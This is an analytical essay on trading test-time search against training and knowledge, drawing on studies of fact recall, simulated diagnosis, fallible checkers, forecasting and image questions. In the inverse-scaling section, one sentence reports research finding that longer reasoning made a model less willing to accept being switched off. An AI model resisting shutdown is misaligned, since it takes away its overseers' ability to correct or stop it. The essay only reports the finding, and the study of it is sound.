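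Search can also help with a fact that a model has stored in only one direction. A model may know where Oasis first played but be unable to say which famous band first played at that club. It could find the answer by listing bands from the right city and recalling where each one first played. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled with such reversed questions, but had no more trouble with them than with direct ones when they could pick the answer from a list. Thinking helped especially with reversed questions. These results fit this kind of search, in which candidates are harder to propose than to judge, but they don't show that the models work this way.

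A chain of reasoning needs every fact in it, so better recall matters more on longer chains, just as accuracy on each step matters more in longer mathematics problems. If a model's chance of recalling each fact rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of recalling all ten facts for a ten-fact question rises from 11% to 35%. But if the model lacks one of those facts and nothing can replace it, the model will fail however well it reasons.

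A model that lacks a fact can often use other knowledge in its place. Li estimates that someone who knows only that an institution dates from the last 500 years or so needs about 9 bits to identify its founding year. A model that knows what the institution teaches, which country it is in and who its first director was might narrow the range to 20 years. This general knowledge would supply 4.6 of the 9 bits and raise the model's chance of guessing the exact year from 0.2% to 5%. The model would still almost always be wrong on a quiz, but a 20-year range may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether the institution is older than a certain law.

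This is consistent with the information limit, because the model already contained the 4.6 bits. But it means longer thinking helps least on tests of obscure facts. These tests are designed to exclude questions that a model can answer by inference, and they accept only exact answers. Many real tasks allow both inference and approximation.

### From single facts to understanding a subject

Li's comparison with other tests gives some idea of how much this matters. The table uses developers' published figures to show how fast the scores of open models of a given size have risen.

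| Test | Models | Gain per month at a given size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (single facts) | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points |

Graduate-level science questions require a lot of knowledge, yet models of the same size have improved at answering them by about 24 points a year. A fixed capacity for obscure facts has evidently not prevented this. This is evidence against assuming that expertise doesn't improve at a given model size just because recall of single facts doesn't.

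The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Newer models may reason better from the same facts, as Li believes. They may also have stored facts that are more useful in place of obscure ones, since developers have little reason to use parameters to store details such as the opening years of minor bridges. A test of obscure facts would miss that change or even count it as a loss. Some models may also have trained on questions very similar to those in the tests, which is more of a problem for well-known tests than for Li's new one.

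Which explanation is right matters to someone who wants to use a model in a specialised job. If the gains come from better reasoning, they should carry over to any subject in which the model knows the basics. If they come from a better choice of facts, they will be largest in the subjects that developers chose to cover, and a model may be excellent at graduate chemistry but poor at the maintenance history of a particular chemical plant. Testing the same models with thinking on and off, on science questions for which they are known to have or lack the required facts, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

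## Whether looking things up can replace knowing them

A model that lacks a fact can often look it up. This avoids the limit on closed-book answers, because the fact no longer has to be in the model's weights. It also gives a model that thinks for longer new information to reason about.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require piecing together hard-to-find information. They increased the model's thinking both with and without a tool for finding documents.

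| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking | 41.2% | 16.6% | 42.2% | 71% |
| More thinking | 53.0% | 8.0% | 39.0% | 87% |

Without the tool, GPT-5 mini got no more questions right even when it wrote nearly 20 times as much, and its rate of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

In the closed-book tests, extra thinking often changed only whether a model was willing to answer. Here GPT-5 mini attempted about the same share of questions (58% and then 61%) but got many more of those right, so it must have learned something. It could have read more documents or thought harder about the ones it had. Separating these explanations would take a test that keeps the documents the same and changes only the thinking budget.

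### The case for a small model that knows little

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has suggested relying on lookup much more. He imagines a "cognitive core", a model with only a few billion parameters that, in a phrase repeated in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". It would reason well and look up most of the facts it needed.

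A small model would have to look up a lot. Li's tests of obscure facts imply that cutting a model from a trillion parameters to three billion would lower its factual recall by about 40 percentage points. But Li also found that models of a given size have improved quickly on reasoning tests while hardly improving on obscure facts, which suggests that reasoning takes up less of a model's capacity than facts do. Stored facts may even interfere with learning to reason, if a model can recall an answer during training instead of working it out.

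In a 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy also explained why developers can't simply train a small model without the facts. He said that models learn by predicting passages from the internet, where examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge. He therefore expected models to grow before they could shrink, because large models would be needed to rewrite the training data in a better form. Another approach is to mark the facts in the training text that a database could supply, and train the model to query the database instead of predicting those facts.

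So far, larger models have generally been better at using tools too. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, notes that they stay coherent for longer over a series of tool calls. This could be because they know more facts or because they do more computation per token, and only the first would be a problem for the cognitive core.

A more basic objection is that looking things up also takes knowledge. A model needs enough knowledge to write the right query, to recognise a relevant answer even if the document uses none of the words in the query, and to notice when a source is probably wrong.

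Suppose a web page lists two drugs as safe to take together, and pages like it list 90% of safe pairs and 10% of unsafe pairs as safe. A model with no knowledge of the drugs might start out 50% confident that they are safe together, and reading the page would raise that to 90%. Another model has learned that both drugs thin the blood and starts at 5%. The same page would raise its confidence to only 32%, so it has good reason to keep looking.

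Looking more things up can partly replace this knowledge. If the first model checks several other pages and finds that most of them disagree, it will change its conclusion. But this works only if the model initiates the check and the other pages are independent, because ten pages that copied the same mistake are no better as evidence than one.

### Diagnosing a patient step by step

A doctor can look up a disease, but to find out what is wrong with a particular patient, the doctor has to ask questions and order tests, and each result affects what to do next. Existing medical AI usually skips these steps and starts with all of the patient's symptoms and results, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026).

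*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI system gets two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model that has the full case reveals findings only on request. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the model makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case, because a missing result would give away that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the diagnosis, and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

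The Microsoft researchers also built MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays all five members of a medical panel. One member keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth keeps costs down, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel makes the model compare more possibilities before it acts, which is a form of search, but it adds nothing to the model's parametric knowledge.

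Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* in October 2026, this time using GPT-5. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians. The more detailed figures below come from Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026) and DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

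| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without reference materials | 22.3% | |
| Doctors with reference materials and the internet | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| MAI-DxO on a tight budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

The doctors' results are a good test of how much looking things up helps. If the two groups of doctors were comparable, access to references added about 14 points, but the doctors who had it still scored 43 points below GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 could get information about the patient but otherwise relied on what it had learned in training. Most of what doctors know about these diseases is in print, so the doctors' main difficulty was probably knowing what to look up.

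The gap may have other explanations. The doctors were generalists working alone on cases that hospitals would often give to teams of specialists. In the 2025 version, where they had no references, they spent only 12 minutes per case on average. The gap was also smaller, but still large, on 325 emergency department cases, where MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

GPT-5 may have seen some of the published cases during training, but this probably didn't matter much. In the 2025 study, MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

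### How knowledge affects which questions a model asks

DoNews describes a patient who had weak legs, kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague diagnosis with several causes. MAI-DxO linked the patient's bleeding gums to stomach surgery and a lack of fruit, proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

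Both systems used the same model, so GPT-5 already knew what scurvy was. It failed because it didn't consider scurvy, and so never ordered the test. Search helped by bringing up a fact the model had stored, which led it to a fact about the patient that it couldn't have stored.

Across all the difficult cases, the panel added only 4.3 points to GPT-5's accuracy, so most of the lead over doctors comes from the model itself, as Antipov points out. But GPT-5 is a reasoning model and was already working through possibilities before it had a panel, so search may have contributed more than 4.3 points.

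Spending more on tests also improved accuracy surprisingly little. The unrestricted version of MAI-DxO cost $4,128 more per patient than the version on a tight budget and was right 3.6 points more often, or about $115,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. The cheaper version must have got most of the useful information from questions and inexpensive tests.

Asking the right question can help a diagnosis more than ordering an expensive scan. In one case from the 2025 study, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel, which also used o3, considered poisoning from something in the hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis,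 for a total of $795.

To test whether a less knowledgeable model could do as well by gathering more information, we need to compare models with the same access to the patient, as Nori and colleagues did in 2025.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |

In the first two rows, o3 spent nearly three times as much as GPT-4o, so it might have done better just because it had more test results. The third row makes that unlikely, because with the panel's help o3 spent less than GPT-4o and its accuracy was still about 30 percentage points higher.

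The panel accounts for some of those 30 points. It raised the accuracy of the models in the study by an average of 11 points and helped the weaker ones most. The rest must come from differences between the models. Nori and colleagues think the weaker models considered too few diagnoses, so they never ordered the tests that would have identified the right one. Critics of the cognitive core would expect this. But o3 is also a reasoning model and GPT-4o isn't, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from medical knowledge and how much from skill at searching.

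Another study suggests that models have more trouble thinking of possibilities than choosing between them. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested language models at several stages of a diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were usually right about the final diagnosis but did worse at listing what the patient might have. A doctor needs that list early, when deciding what to test for.

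A better experiment would test each model on the same cases in two ways, once with all the findings given at the start and once with the model having to ask for them. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used a setup much like the first, giving the model a summary of the whole case. If a model gets a case right only when it is given all the findings, it asked the wrong questions. Getting a case wrong both ways would suggest a lack of knowledge or poor reasoning, and changing the thinking budget would help show which. Running this with a small model and a large one would be a fair test of the cognitive core in medicine.

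### Facts that nobody has written down

The simulated patients were much easier to question than real ones because they answered every question accurately. Test results arrived at once, and the systems didn't have to examine anyone or interpret a scan. None of the difficult cases involved a healthy person. Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO with real patients at a hospital in Boston and compare its conclusions with those of doctors who assess the same people independently.

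Outside a simulation, some of the facts a model needs aren't in any document. For example, a model couldn't have looked up the cues that Klein's intensive-care nurses relied on before researchers interviewed the nurses. A model can do some of this interviewing itself, but only if it knows what to ask and the person can put the answer into words. A written description may never be as good as practice for skills such as judging by touch whether a joint is tight enough.

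Other facts can't be looked up because nobody knows them yet, and finding them takes an experiment. Suppose a fault in a manufacturing process has 1,000 equally likely causes, and each experiment gives a yes or no answer after three months. With *t* experiments, a team can distinguish at most 2^*t* causes, so it needs at least ten experiments to be sure of finding the right one. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, this takes at least two and a half years.

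Thinking harder can help the team choose experiments that each rule out half of the remaining causes, instead of testing causes one at a time. But without other information, the team will still need at least ten experiments. Running them all at the same time would cut the wait to three months, though the team often can't design all ten in advance.

Knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed. An engineer who has seen similar faults and can narrow the 1,000 causes to 30 needs only five experiments, which saves 15 months. If a manual contained the same information, a model without the engineer's experience could narrow the causes just as far in seconds, as long as it knew to look there. Existing knowledge is therefore most valuable to a model when the missing facts are slow or expensive to get.

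## Whether search helps when nothing can check the answer

A model can have all the facts it needs and still fail to pick out the right answer from those it generates. There is no proof checker for a contract, a study plan or an election forecast, so the choice depends on judgement that is sometimes wrong. More attempts then produce more right answers, but also more wrong answers that look right.

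### A checker that makes mistakes

Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability *p*, and a checker passes a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. An attempt is right and passes with probability *pt*. It is wrong and passes anyway with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a hard problem has *p* = 1% and a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, then 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 right answers that pass and 495 wrong ones that also pass. An accepted answer is therefore right only about 17% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

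For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the checker could pass only about one in every 900 wrong answers. Adding a second check that also passes 5% of wrong answers would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 80%, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The second check would add nothing if it passed the same wrong answers as the first.

Adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. If the answer is convincing enough to fool 60% of judges, one judge accepts it 60% of the time, but a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns of this effect when language models that share blind spots act as judges.

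### Weak programmers and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit on two sets of short programming problems. Each set has an original version with a few tests per problem and an extended version with many more. The researchers accepted a program if it passed the original tests and counted it as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. They generated at least 200 programs per problem on one set and 50 on the other.

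The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o answering once. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* seems to report the opposite, that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass. The strong model's wrong answers pass more often, but 95% of its accepted answers are right, compared with 71% for the weak model.

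Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts, although the formula gives a constant share for any one problem. The share rises because the model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where most answers that pass the checker are wrong. In the hypothetical example below, each attempt has a 90% chance of being right on half of the problems and a 1% chance on the other half. The checker passes 5% of wrong answers, and the model stops at the first answer that passes.

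| Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 2.7% | 42.8 |
| 2 | 50.2% | 5.1% | 45.2 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 19.3% | 34.2 |
| No limit | 58.1% | 41.9% | 16.3 |

If wrong answers do no harm, more attempts are always better, but if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after two. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all.

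The models were from 2024, the problems were simple, and the method accepted the first program that passed. A better method could collect many passing programs, run them on new inputs and compare their outputs. If the right programs agree and the wrong ones fail in different ways, the largest group with matching outputs will be right even if it is only 17% of the total. This would fail if most of the wrong programs shared the same bug.

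Some evidence suggests that models can improve on programming problems without a checker. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) used self-play with one model in two different roles. With no checker for the target problem, the average accuracy of eight answers rose by 35 percentage points on a selected set of programming problems. The method didn't help when the model almost never produced a right answer to begin with.

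### When longer reasoning leads away from the answer

The same problem arises in a single long chain of thought, because the model has to judge for itself which ideas to keep. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which models make this judgment badly.

In the simplest task, the model has to count two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, in a question that also contains irrelevant statistics or computer code. The answer is always 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was statistics, and to about 80% when it was code. Its reasoning included attempts to use everything in the question, and often returned to the distraction after raising the simple answer.

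OpenAI's o3 resisted these distractions but had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. o3 tended to apply the famous puzzle's complicated solution. It did better when the researchers added irrelevant material, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades poorly. Giving it data on 8 or 16 other real students, including their grades, largely fixed this.

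The researchers also tested models on logic puzzles and on questions about whether they would mind being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly.

Some of the most striking results don't show that longer reasoning caused the errors. In one version of the experiment, Gema and colleagues let each model answer a question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. On counting questions with five distractions, DeepSeek's R1 was 70% accurate in its shortest answers and 30% accurate in its longest. But confusion may lead a model to write more. Setting the thinking budget is a better test of cause, and when the researchers did this, R1 showed no such fall. Opus 4's accuracy on the counting tasks declined in both versions. On the logic puzzles, longer answers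 were less accurate for all three models the paper examines in detail, but a larger budget clearly hurt only R1.

Gema and colleagues also found no such declines on standard arithmetic tests, so these tasks show that longer reasoning can do harm, not that it usually does.

Newer models still make some of the same mistakes, but rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These mistakes made up less than 1% of all answers, even though the researchers had kept only questions that some earlier model got wrong. More thinking generally helped on this test or made little difference. The test didn't include the 2025 questions, so the results can't show whether the 2026 models would still lose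 accuracy on those.

### Choosing among answers that are all partly right

On a mathematics problem with no checker, a vote among many answers can be less accurate than a single answer. If each attempt has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 45% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote over thousands of attempts will almost always pick the wrong one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) discusses how extra samples can worsen the answer in this way.

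Legal advice and research reports are harder to vote on because no two are the same. The media and information company Thomson Reuters gave Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B further training in fields such as law, tax and journalism. Its report on the resulting model, *Thomson* (2026), compares several methods of producing such advice and reports, all using the same number of tokens. Some picked the best of several answers, some searched step by step, some revised one answer repeatedly, and one, called fusion, had the model write a new answer based on several drafts.

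As the model wrote more drafts, the best one in the pool kept improving, so search did produce better answers, but they were hard to identify. Picking the draft that a trained scoring model rated highest recovered only 15% of the gap between an average draft and the best one, because the ratings had little to do with true quality. Fusion recovered about 40%. If an average draft scored 60 and the best scored 70, picking would give 61.5 and fusion about 64.

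These percentages may be too low. If the final grading is noisy, the highest grade is partly due to luck, and the gap looks larger than it is.

Fusion with three drafts raised scores on eight tests by 1.4 to 8.8 points, and an outside company measured the three largest gains. The researchers tested five kinds of task further, and doubling the computation made results no better or slightly worse on four of them. The report also gives a rare direct comparison of search with training on open-ended work, using the average score on four groups of tests.

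| | One answer | Fusion of three drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, without the extra training | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Thomson | 71.9 | 73.9 |

The extra training helped slightly more than a fourfold increase in computation per question. Since more drafts rarely helped, Qwen probably couldn't have gained much by continuing to search. It also gained three times as much from fusion as Thomson did, which Junghanns's rule for chess programs would predict. But the training taught Thomson both facts about law and tax and how to plan and write reports, so we can't attribute the whole difference to knowledge.

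Small models seem to have a different problem, which is that their answers to open-ended questions vary too little. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested models with about 2 or 3 billion parameters. Voting raised their accuracy in mathematics from 64% to 74%, but improved open-ended answers by only a fraction of a point. Almost all of the 64 answers a model gave to a typical open-ended question meant the same thing, so choosing among them made little difference. Making the models answer more randomly only lowered the quality.

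Other studies have had more success with selection. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), picking the answer that a judge model preferred worked better as the number of answers grew. In the paper's step-by-step search, the judge had a list of what a good answer should contain. Such a list supplies knowledge that the judge would otherwise need. For most real questions, somebody would have to write the list first.

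A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for an external check. In *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) found that choosing the most confident answer fails badly on complex tasks, where high confidence throughout often means that the model never explored an alternative. Kahneman and Klein similarly warned against relying on human experts' confidence in their own judgments.

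More computation can also improve judging. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a model selects answers better when it uses a finer scale, judges each answer several times and scores each criterion separately. But strong models could still get much better at picking the right answer. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) finds that, over several attempts, even leading models often produce right answers to agent tasks that they fail on a single try. With one recent selection method, the gap between producing a right answer and picking it widened as the number of attempts grew.

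### Designing experiments

A researcher with limited computing time has to judge which experiments are worth running before seeing the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested designed the experiments, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the model interpreted the results. Every run used the same coding agent and had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

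The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, Opus 5.5 would typically reach it in about 17. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

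Better scaffolding (the software and instructions around a model) probably explains little of this progress, because the coding agent stayed the same and most of the models used the same simple setup. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do its own coding as well, its efficiency hardly changed, going from 0.84 to 0.80 times the experts'.

Longer thinking explains some of it. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 rose with its thinking budget, and requiring it to think much more between experiments made it a further 1.38 times as efficient, though the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. With the extra thinking, it often wrote down a numerical prediction for an experiment and decided in advance when to stop it. But that gain equals only about six weeks of progress at the recent rate, and the extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%.

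The rest must come from what training put into the newer models, which could be facts about machine learning or skill in using those facts. To separate the two, researchers could give Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 the same number of tokens per experiment, and give Opus 4.5 notes written by Opus 5.5 on relevant methods. If the notes closed most of the gap, Opus 4.5 had mainly lacked facts.

TasteVal also gives more direct evidence that judgement is improving. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. This resembles a chess program's evaluation, since a model that predicts well can skip experiments that would fail. Models have closed about half of the gap between repeating the last score and the best possible prediction. This progress has been slow and steady since GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't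 obviously explain why efficiency started to double so quickly.

However, the models in the main test did have a checker. After each experiment they saw a score that closely tracked the final one. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this score and didn't tell the models how it was calculated.

| | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

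Efficiency fell by about half, although the drop isn't statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts had seen the score, so the right-hand column understates how well the models would compare with experts who hadn't. Without the score, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often found public data that resembled what it expected in the final test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which often predicted the final result poorly. Opus 5.0 remained about nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5, so the newer model's advantage doesn't seem to depend on having a checker.

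The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

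Anthropic built another test, TASTE, to measure whether a model can choose a research problem worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test. Results can take years to show whether a choice was good, so TASTE instead uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers could lose points for disagreeing with them, as MYCIN could have in its evaluation.

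### Forecasting

Forecasters can't check their answers until the outcome is known. The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot-makers forecast 348 questions, and the professionals answered 96 of them. The professionals outscored the best bots by about 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the professionals answered 99. The gap had almost closed, but with only 99 questions, a small difference between bots and professionals could easily be due to chance.

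The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate test comparing models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Most of Metaculus's questions resolve within months, so the results provide little evidence about the long-term political forecasts on which Tetlock's experts did badly.

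Forecasting suits repeated attempts unusually well, because a bot can average its answers instead of picking one. Suppose each forecast has a typical error of *σ* and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* forecasts then has a typical error of

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With *σ* = 20 percentage points and *ρ* = 0.5, averaging five forecasts cuts the error from 20 to 15.5, but averaging a million cuts it only to 14.1. The remaining error is shared by all the forecasts, and reducing it takes better information or a better model.

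Metaculus identified averaging as one of the best practices in 2025. After the autumn 2025 tournament, it surveyed 39 developers and concluded that when everyone uses leading models, choices about scaffolding make a much larger difference. This explains why some bots beat others in the same season, but scaffolding didn't necessarily produce the improvement from year to year, because the models changed too.

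Metaculus already collects some of the data needed to find out. Its *FutureEval* ranks models that all get the same fixed prompt and also runs tournaments for developers' own bots. If the models on the fixed prompt improved as much as the tournament bots, scaffolding contributed little. A fuller test would run the 2025 bots with 2026 models and the 2026 bots with 2025 models on the same new questions. Every bot should get the same news articles, because the older models know less about recent events and some bots may otherwise find and copy a betting market's odds. Varying the thinking budget would then show how much of the models' own improvement comes from longer search.

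### Seeing what is in a picture

Humanity's First Exam shows most clearly where extra thinking fails. It has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four similar ones, and more than half include a picture. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The models had no tools. People who tried one question from each group were right 91% of the time, typically within a minute or so.

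The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, these models succeeded on only 86% of groups on average. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six of its attempts. Voting could fix many of the occasional mistakes but not these consistent ones.

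Mistakes in reading pictures made up 73% of wrong answers. Reducing the thinking effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its success on groups of mathematical and symbolic questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on picture questions only from 69.9% to 66.8%. If a model sees five mugs where there are six, it can reason correctly about the five and still be wrong. Much as with missing facts, thinking can bring out details that a quick answer overlooked, but it can't restore what the model never took in from the picture.

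Newer models have nevertheless improved on pictures while thinking less. The scores below are for whole groups, with each model at its highest effort.

| | Average thinking, in tokens | Mathematical and symbolic | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4,665 | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,951 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 382 | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 204 | 98.3% | 90.2% |

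Neither longer search nor scaffolding can explain these gains, because the models answered in a single step without tools. The newer models must either get more information from a picture or use that information better. Giving the older models an accurate written description of each picture would distinguish these explanations. If Fable 5.1 then did as well as Fable 5.2, its weakness was in getting information from the picture. Letting both models enlarge parts of the picture would show how much of the remaining weakness a simple tool could remove.

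## What the trade implies for capability forecasts

Anyone who forecasts what AI will be able to do has to assume something about how far longer thinking can replace training. Suppose that, with today's thinking budget, a model would need 1,000 times as much training computation to do a certain job well. Training computation grows fourfold a year and the thinking budget grows tenfold. If it takes *r* times as much search to replace a tenfold increase in training, the number of years until the model can do the job is

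3 / (log₁₀ 4 + 1/log₁₀ *r*),

where the 3 stands for the three tenfold increases it needs.

| Search needed to replace a tenfold increase in training | Years to wait | Years to wait if search can replace a tenfold increase at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 15 times, as in Hex | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| No amount is enough | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the middle column, the exchange rate changes the wait by up to three years. In the last column it hardly matters, because search soon replaces as much training as it can and the developer has to do the rest of the training. Such a low limit on how much training search can replace is realistic. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated a limit of about tenfold for repeated sampling when checking the answers takes a lot of computation.

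Knowledge and search also grow at the same time. Berliner's group predicted how deeper search would affect chess programs if their knowledge stayed the same, but Deep Blue's builders then increased both search depth and knowledge.

### One model, two tests

The exchange rate can differ so much between tasks that one model needs two forecasts. Suppose a model gets 40% right on a test of obscure facts. By Li's estimate, another 16 points would take about ten times the parameters. Suppose also that thinking adds 2 points, close to the average Li found, and that thinking longer adds nothing more.

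The second test has an exact checker and five equally sized groups of problems. The model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is 50% in the easiest group, then 5%, 0.5%, 0.05% and zero in the others. The coverage formula gives the model's score for any number of attempts.

| Computation per question | Checked problems | Obscure facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% | 26% |
| 10 | 29% | 42% | 36% |
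| 100 | 49% | 42% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 42% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 42% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 42% | 61% |

A forecaster who saw only the averages in the first four rows would find a steady gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase and expect 75% in the last row. The actual average in that row is 61%. Nearly all the improvement comes from one test, which the average doesn't show. A company whose work resembles the other test would pay 100,000 times as much per question for a gain of 2 points.

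A model with ten times the parameters would score about 58% on the factual test. If it were also ten times as likely to solve each of the harder problems, it would need only a tenth as many attempts. So a larger model could help on both tests, while more search helps only with the problems.

### What longer thinking costs

*The Promise of Reasoning Models* (Epoch AI, 2025) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that reasoning models could change the economics of AI. Language models have so far resembled ordinary software, which is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer, and this favours a few large companies. If developers use the next hundredfold increase in computation for answering customers' questions instead of for training, each customer will cost more to serve, and smaller companies may find it easier to compete.

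Ord also considers the opposite possibility, that developers will keep the extra computation for themselves. They could have a model reason at length, train the next model on the results, and repeat the process, much as AlphaGo Zero turned search into knowledge. He expects neither use to dominate, because earlier methods of trading training for search favoured roughly equal amounts of computation for each, but he calls this a guess based on limited data.

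Falling costs could make expensive answers a temporary problem. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell tenfold a year, a score that now takes a hundred times the usual spending per question would take the usual amount in two years. At that rate, where search works, an expensive demonstration is a reasonable indication of what models will soon do cheaply.

The rate at which models of a given size improve probably varies with the kind of test. They have improved quickly on graduate-level science questions, which require a lot of knowledge, so a smaller and cheaper model can soon match an older one's score.

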